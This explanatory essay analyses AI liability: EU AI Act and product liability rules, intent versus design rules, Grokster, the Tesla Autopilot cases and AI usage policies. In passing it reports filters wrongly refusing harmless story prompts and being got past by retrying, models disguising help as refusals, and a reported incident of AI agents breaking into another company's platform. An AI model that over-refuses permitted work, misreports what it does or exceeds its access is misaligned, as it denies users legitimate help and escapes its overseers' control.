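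The bans differ in how they treat intent. The ban on manipulation applies to a system whose objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, so a provider doesn't need to have wanted the harm. The ban on inferring employees' emotions at work is narrower for providers, because it covers putting a system into service "for this specific purpose". If a manager uploaded a video of a staff meeting to a general chatbot and asked who looked unhappy, the chatbot's provider could reasonably rely on those words, but the manager's employer would still be breaking the ban. The newest ban, on tools for making sexual deepfakes, covers both intended and foreseeable output.

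### The statement that model providers must write

The Act separates AI systems, such as chatbots, from the general-purpose models inside them. A model by itself is not high-risk, and Article 53 gives its provider different duties. The provider must keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national regulators can request, and supply a second set of documents to companies that build on the model. Annexes XI and XII require both sets to state the tasks the model is intended to perform, the types of system it can go into and the applicable acceptable use policies.

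The EU therefore requires a stated intended use for most general-purpose models. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The annexes require disclosure but do not specify how narrow the tasks must be or what a usage policy must forbid, so the broad descriptions that developers already write may be enough.

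Unlike California's SB 53, Article 53 doesn't require the provider to publish these statements, so an injured person might never see them. But a regulator can compare them with the advertisements, and a provider that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine.

A narrow statement of intended use would not reduce the duties that come with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the provider must then assess and reduce large-scale risks whatever it says the model is for. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) says the Act regulates systems by their risks and models by "their capabilities".

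If another company builds a hiring tool on the model, that company is the tool's provider and decides its intended purpose. Article 25(4) requires the company to have a written agreement with the model's supplier about the information and technical help it needs. That paragraph has no exception for a supplier that has ruled out high-risk uses, although such a supplier could refuse to deal with the company.

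### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The amendment moved the start date for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 25's start date moved too, so the hotel group has about a year before it could become a provider. Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on a lack of technical standards detailing how companies should comply. European Parliament Research counted one published standard by October.

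Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the amendment's recitals, a provider can keep selling the same type and model of system as long as its design stays the same. Chatbot developers replace the underlying models every few months, so few are likely to benefit from the exemption for long.

The rules for general-purpose models, including Article 53, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

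### The Product Liability Directive

A person injured by a chatbot cannot claim damages under the AI Act. They may be able to under the EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), where the company's stated purpose matters much less. The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, and liability under it is strict.

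Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use", along with its design, instructions and presentation. According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration or a child using a product in a way that children predictably do. The stated intended use is thus part of the presentation, and a court can consider other uses as well.

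Again according to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also cannot use its contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms would therefore be a weak contractual defence in Europe. It might still reduce the damages, because courts may take account of the injured person's own fault.

The AI Act's classification can affect what an injured user has to prove in a product liability claim. A court must presume that a product is defective if it did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the person suffered. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems probably qualify. If a developer's exclusion clause keeps its chatbot out of the high-risk category, an injured user loses that presumption and has to prove the defect in some other way. The court can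 still order the company to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible, and can presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Under its recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss are not enough on their own. An applicant whom the chatbot ranked unfairly would have to sue under discrimination law instead. The retired teacher would not be covered even if she lived in Europe, since she lost only money. Fraud is not one of the uses in Annex III, so the messages that deceived her would not make the chatbot high-risk.

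## Whether intent rules change products or only wording

Under both the American inducement cases and the EU's test of intended purpose, a company can improve its legal position by editing its documents. Critics of intent rules worry that companies will do nothing else. A company liable only for what it intended can lower its legal risk either by making misuse rarer or by removing evidence that it wanted misuse. Safeguards cost money and annoy some customers, while changing a slogan costs almost nothing. If courts infer intent mainly from a company's words, changing the slogan makes the company less likely to lose a lawsuit but doesn't reduce the harm.

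### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer expects misuse of its chatbot to cause $10 million of harm a year. Safeguards would cost $2 million a year and cut the harm to $2 million. Rewording the advertisements and usage policy would cost $50,000 and cut the chance that a court finds bad intent from 30% to 3%. Under a design rule, the wording makes no difference, and the chance of liability is 90% without safeguards and 5% with them. A developer found liable pays for all the harm.

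The developer's expected cost is what it spends plus the chance of liability multiplied by the harm. Rewording under the intent rule has an expected cost of $0.05 million plus 3% of $10 million, or $0.35 million.

| The developer's choice | Harm that remains | Cost under the intent rule | Cost under the design rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $10m | $3m | $9m |
| Reword only | $10m | $0.35m | $9.05m |
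| Add safeguards only | $2m | $2.6m | $2.1m |
| Reword and add safeguards | $2m | $2.11m | $2.15m |

Under the intent rule, the developer changes only its wording. Adding safeguards would cost it another $1.76 million and prevent $8 million of harm to other people, but it has no financial reason to add them. Under the design rule, it adds the safeguards and keeps its slogans.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 3% chance of losing after rewording alone. If the court counts missing safeguards as evidence of intent, that chance might be 25%. Rewording alone would then have an expected cost of $2.55 million, and the developer's cheapest option would be to reword and add safeguards, at $2.11 million. Adding safeguards becomes the better choice once the chance of losing after rewording alone reaches about 21%.

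Under footnote 12 of *Grokster*, American copyright law lets a missing filter support other proof of intent but not replace it. A developer that has chosen its words carefully from the start leaves no other proof, so the missing filter cannot establish its intent. Justice Sotomayor's approach in *Cox* would make careful wording less protective, because a company's knowledge could sometimes count as intent.

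Courts can punish intentional wrongdoing with extra damages, but in this example safeguards would be worth buying only if a finding of intent cost the developer more than eight times the harm.

Real companies can't always change their wording so easily. An advertisement that hints at an unlawful use may bring in customers, so a company that drops it loses revenue. Old drafts and emails also survive, as StreamCast's did. The example best fits a new company that takes legal advice before it writes anything.

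### What file-sharing developers did after Grokster

File-sharing developers could get such advice free. In January 2006, seven months after the Supreme Court's decision, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, issued a new edition of *IAAL* (short for "I am a lawyer"), its legal guide for them. Its author, Fred von Lohmann (2006), had represented StreamCast in the case. He told developers they could do little to settle the question of their intent, because a court might consider every email, support message and piece of marketing. They were more likely to succeed in avoiding anything that looked like an act of encouragement.

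Von Lohmann therefore listed texts to check, including websites, press releases, newsletters, screenshots, testimonials and answers to common questions. He advised developers to be careful with forums where users discussed infringement, and with customer support. If a user wrote that the software had acted strangely while he was downloading *The Matrix*, a helpful reply could look like assistance with infringement. Von Lohmann also recommended promoting lawful uses "sincerely, and enthusiastically" and collecting testimonials from people who used the software lawfully.

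Most of that advice was about wording, but some was about the software. The older kinds of copyright liability depended partly on whether a developer knew of infringement or could control its users. Von Lohmann suggested designs that gave the developer no control, with no remote kill switches or automatic updates. He also suggested leaving search to other companies and dropping the user agreement, because copyright owners had cited such contracts as proof of control.

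The law did change products, but it rewarded developers for being unable to stop misuse. That incentive came mainly from the rules on knowledge and control, so it is more a warning about those rules than about inducement. AI developers have done the opposite and publish long usage policies, probably because a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can't plausibly deny having control.

In *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities* (2012), an article drawn from her book *Code Wars*, the law scholar Rebecca Giblin examined what happened to file sharing after the copyright owners won. Most commercial companies that had behaved like Grokster settled and left the market. By late 2006, FastTrack, the network behind the program Kazaa, had fallen to 0.06% of German file-sharing traffic. But people kept sharing files, and a media measurement company estimated that 9.35 million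 were doing so at any one time in 2007. The software hosting site SourceForge listed 2,180 projects under "file sharing" in October 2007 and 3,502 fourteen months later.

Many people had moved to BitTorrent, which Bram Cohen had written for distributing large files lawfully. His company consistently promoted lawful uses and tried to keep infringing files out of its own search engine. A 2010 study of 1,000 BitTorrent files classed 89% as infringing, but critics questioned its method. FurthurNet, an earlier program for the same community of music fans, had limited sharing to music by artists who allowed it, but Cohen included no such filter. Giblin thought a court might treat the omission as evidence of intent, but when she wrote, nobody had sued any provider of BitTorrent software over its users' infringement.

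Giblin explains this partly by the fact that inducement liability depends on a developer's conduct and not on the technology, so winning against one BitTorrent developer would have left everyone else free to distribute a nearly identical program. She also quotes Tim Wu, another law professor, who called *Grokster* an example of the "Miss Manners' School of Jurisprudence" because he thought the companies lost for being brash.

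Giblin's evidence does not fully support her claim that the decision led directly to more file-sharing programs. She made her first SourceForge count more than two years after the ruling, and she acknowledges that no reliable statistics cover the whole period. Faster home connections might have produced the same growth. Her figures do show that the intent rule removed companies that had courted infringers, and that infringement continued through programs whose authors had not courted them.

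The lesson applies only partly to AI, because she attributes the spread to how cheaply anyone could write the software. The computer scientist Edward Felten published a working file-sharing program of fifteen lines, and a challenger cut that to six. Nobody can train a leading general-purpose model that cheaply, so suing one of the few developers that can would leave fewer replacements. But adapting a downloadable model costs far less, so an intent rule could close an app called "Undress Her" and leave a dozen similar tools with blander names online.

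### Tesla and the word "Autopilot"

A product's name can itself be the problem, as it was with Tesla's driver-assistance features. Tesla sold them as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although the cars could not drive safely without a person watching the road. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

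In August 2025 a Miami jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, had argued that Tesla's choice of the name "Autopilot" showed it was willing to mislead people (Value The Markets, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*). Tesla had objected to the jury hearing Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot (Electrek, *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

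The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective, so they did not have to prove that Tesla wanted drivers to look away. The name still mattered because a driver who believes a car drives itself may pay less attention. Such marketing is part of the danger, so better wording can make the product safer. An AI usage policy that hardly anyone reads has much less effect on behavior.

In a separate case over the names, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla in November 2023 of misleading advertising. Tesla's website had described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative judge's conclusion that both names were misleading and unlawful. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025),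 the agency instead gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot".

Tesla stopped using the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided any suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed its other product name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The agency noted that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla ran the advertisements "and cannot now". The case led Tesla to change its wording, which was reasonable because the DMV had objected to misleading wording.

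Tesla also changed what it sold. In January it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, and it made its supervised self-driving feature available only by subscription, at $99 a month. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) remarks that the change conveniently pushed owners towards a paid feature. It is therefore hard to say how much of the change was due to the DMV.

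Tesla's appeal from the Miami verdict is pending. Business groups argue in a brief that the verdict would create a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Their objection is a common one to design rules, that jurors end up deciding how engineers should build things. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

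### OpenAI's rule on medical and legal advice

In October 2025 OpenAI merged its separate usage policies into one list for all its products. The new list barred tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Some news reports took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering questions about health and law. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, replied publicly that the model's behaviour had not changed and that the rule was not new. Earlier policies had placed a similar restriction on companies building products with OpenAI's models.

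This comes close to a pure change of wording, but there is little sign that OpenAI made it as a legal defence, and tidying up several overlapping documents is ordinary. The rule would still help OpenAI's defence if Scott Winters, who blames ChatGPT for a delay in his treatment, had to prove that the company wanted people to use the chatbot in place of a doctor.

It would help much less against his actual claims of negligence and defective design, because ChatGPT kept answering health questions and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health three months later. The mismatch resembles the one between OpenAI's terms and its Model Spec in the Raine case.

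### Whether developers enforce their policies

A usage policy affects the product if the model refuses forbidden requests, or if the company acts against the people who make them. Outsiders can test refusals fairly easily, but they can see very little of how the company acts against accounts.

*BMMS* (2026) measures how well models follow written rules taken from developers' specifications and from statutes, but it omits the rules a court would most want information about. It excludes 88 rules, 18% of the total, because testing them would have meant asking for content that the developers' usage policies forbid. All but one of the excluded rules came from the developers' own specifications. A policy that bans harmful requests therefore also discourages researchers from checking whether the model refuses them.

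The researchers argue that the omission makes models look worse than they are, since leading models follow flat refusal rules most reliably. That is plausible for blunt requests. A review in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) reports that models reliably refuse people who ask outright for suicide methods but respond inconsistently to ambiguous signs of distress.

Counting refusals can also mislead. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a case study of requests for help spying on people, warns that a model may word its answer as a refusal and still give substantial practical help. It adds that a request about software or data analysis can sound neutral enough to get past filters trained on openly harmful language.

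*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), an audit of models against the safety policies they state for themselves, deals with part of the problem by sorting answers in two stages. It counts very short replies containing "can't help" as refusals, then uses a second AI model to judge the unclear ones. Even a careful count like this measures only the model. A developer's model could refuse well while its safety team ignores repeat offenders, or the reverse.

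Most of what the public knows about action against accounts comes from the companies. The surveillance study cites an OpenAI disclosure, Operation Peer Review, as proof that the company can disrupt this sort of misuse. It also criticizes OpenAI for giving little detail on whether its automated classifiers had worked.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades developers on what they disclose. Its five measures for acceptable use policies include whether the company explains how it enforces the policy and publishes enforcement statistics, an idea borrowed from reporting rules for social media. Such statistics would be better evidence of the developer's purpose than the policy itself, but they could also hurt the developer, as Cox's 32 terminations did before a jury.

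The policies differ more than one would expect if lawyers had merely copied a safe formula. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) found that the lists from xAI, DeepSeek and Google were shorter and broader than their rivals'. All the companies it compared banned incitement to violence, and all but xAI mentioned bullying, humiliating or shaming people. Around the same time, users made pornographic likenesses with Grok even though xAI banned them, so the omission may not explain those pictures.

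Other clauses are about liability. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied the terms of six AI services from a European consumer's perspective and raised concerns that the companies leave users liable for the output while reserving wide rights to use it themselves. Contracts normally divide risk, and these clauses reveal little about how the service behaves.

### The case for intent rules

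A ban written to satisfy lawyers can still change a product. Engineers need a written rule before they can train a model to follow it, and a safety team needs one before it can close an account without seeming arbitrary. Once a company publishes a ban, its own staff can cite it when arguing about whether to release something. Customers and attorneys general can cite it too, as Virginia and Oregon are doing against xAI. The company then has to live up to the ban or face a claim of deception.

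Intent rules also protect useful general tools. Before the *Grokster* decision, Boing Boing (2005) warned that the film studios wanted technology makers to foresee every way their products could be used to infringe copyright and design against it. Web browsers, email programs and music players would have failed that test. The Court adopted the narrower inducement rule, but even that worried the EFF, which predicted in *MGM v. Grokster* that uncertainty would "chill innovators". Two decades later the prediction looks too gloomy, although nobody can count the products that investors declined to fund.

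A design rule can err in the opposite direction from an intent rule, by encouraging safeguards that cost more than the harm they prevent. If the invented developer's safeguards also block honest work worth $7 million a year to its customers, the safeguards, the remaining harm and the lost work total $11 million, against $10 million of harm without the safeguards. A developer that ignores its customers' losses still installs them, because they reduce its own costs from $9 million to $2.1 million. If it bore the whole $7 million loss, for example because customers left or paid less, its costs with the safeguards would be $9.1 million, and it would narrowly decide against them.

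Courts applying the risk-utility test are supposed to count lost usefulness, but jurors see the injured person and not the thousands of people a filter turned away.

AI filters sometimes block honest work. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, describes "overzealous" filters. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 repeatedly rejected four harmless story prompts as cyberattack material. Trying again got past some refusals, and explaining that the content was fictional got past others. A person with bad intentions could do the same, so some of the burden on honest users brought little protection in return.

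*Even GPT Can Reject Me* argues that an abrupt refusal may also harm a person in severe distress, and proposes that models close such conversations with more compassion. After a death, plaintiffs could therefore argue either that the chatbot should have stopped talking or that it stopped too suddenly. A design rule leaves the developer to guess which claim will reach court, while an intent rule would excuse either choice if the developer made it in good faith.

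### What warnings cost the companies that give them

Companies can also change their wording by saying less about danger. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a San Francisco state court to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the nonprofits allege that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say* had already discussed whether anyone could sue on the basis of companies' warnings of danger.

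Much of the plaintiffs' introduction consists of the defendants' own words. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Musk on "civilization destruction", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on the need to keep control of superintelligence. Two days before the suit, Anthropic amended its share-offering filing, which warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

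Some of these quotations are stronger evidence than others. Altman made his remark before he ran OpenAI, and it concerns AI in general. Anthropic's filing is a formal document about its own business, but companies have to tell investors about serious risks, and their lawyers usually describe those risks broadly. This year's incidents give the plaintiffs more concrete evidence, such as the July escape in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform. The plaintiffs allege that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions". On that theory, a developer's good intentions are no defence, because the danger is that the model may not do what the developer intended.

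Even if the suit fails, it could teach executives to keep quiet. If they do, the public loses warnings from the people who know the technology best, and legislators lose some of their best reasons to act. Companies that gave no warnings would also look more innocent than companies that gave them.

An intent rule discourages testing and disclosure less than a knowledge rule does. A warning is close to the opposite of encouragement, and after *Cox* even certain knowledge of misuse would not make a company liable for its users' copyright infringement. Under an intent rule, boasts and jokes about misuse put a company at risk. Under a knowledge rule, a company that tests its model and publishes the results gives its opponents evidence, while one that never tests has less to disclose. The willful blindness doctrine only partly solves this problem, since it applies only to a company that already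 strongly suspects the truth.

A design rule under which courts ask what a careful developer would have discovered falls between rules that change products and rules that change only wording. Silence does little to protect the company, because it is responsible for risks it should have found. But plaintiffs still want proof that managers knew, since it impresses juries and can lead to punitive damages, so companies still have a reason to write less down.

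Lawmakers could reduce that pressure without excusing the harm. Congress could limit the use of published safety tests as evidence, much as the federal evidence rules do for repairs made after an injury, and still let plaintiffs prove the danger by other means. The bills that offer immunity in return for documentation go much further, because they would also bar negligence claims.

Inside the company, the choice is whether colleagues put problems in writing. A cautious lawyer who has read von Lohmann's advice, or the emails in *Cox*, might tell the staff to raise problems by telephone. In the retired teacher's case, the testers would then not have written their report on fake bank messages. Her lawyers would have been without their best exhibit, and the managers would not have had the document most likely to persuade them to pay for a fraud filter.
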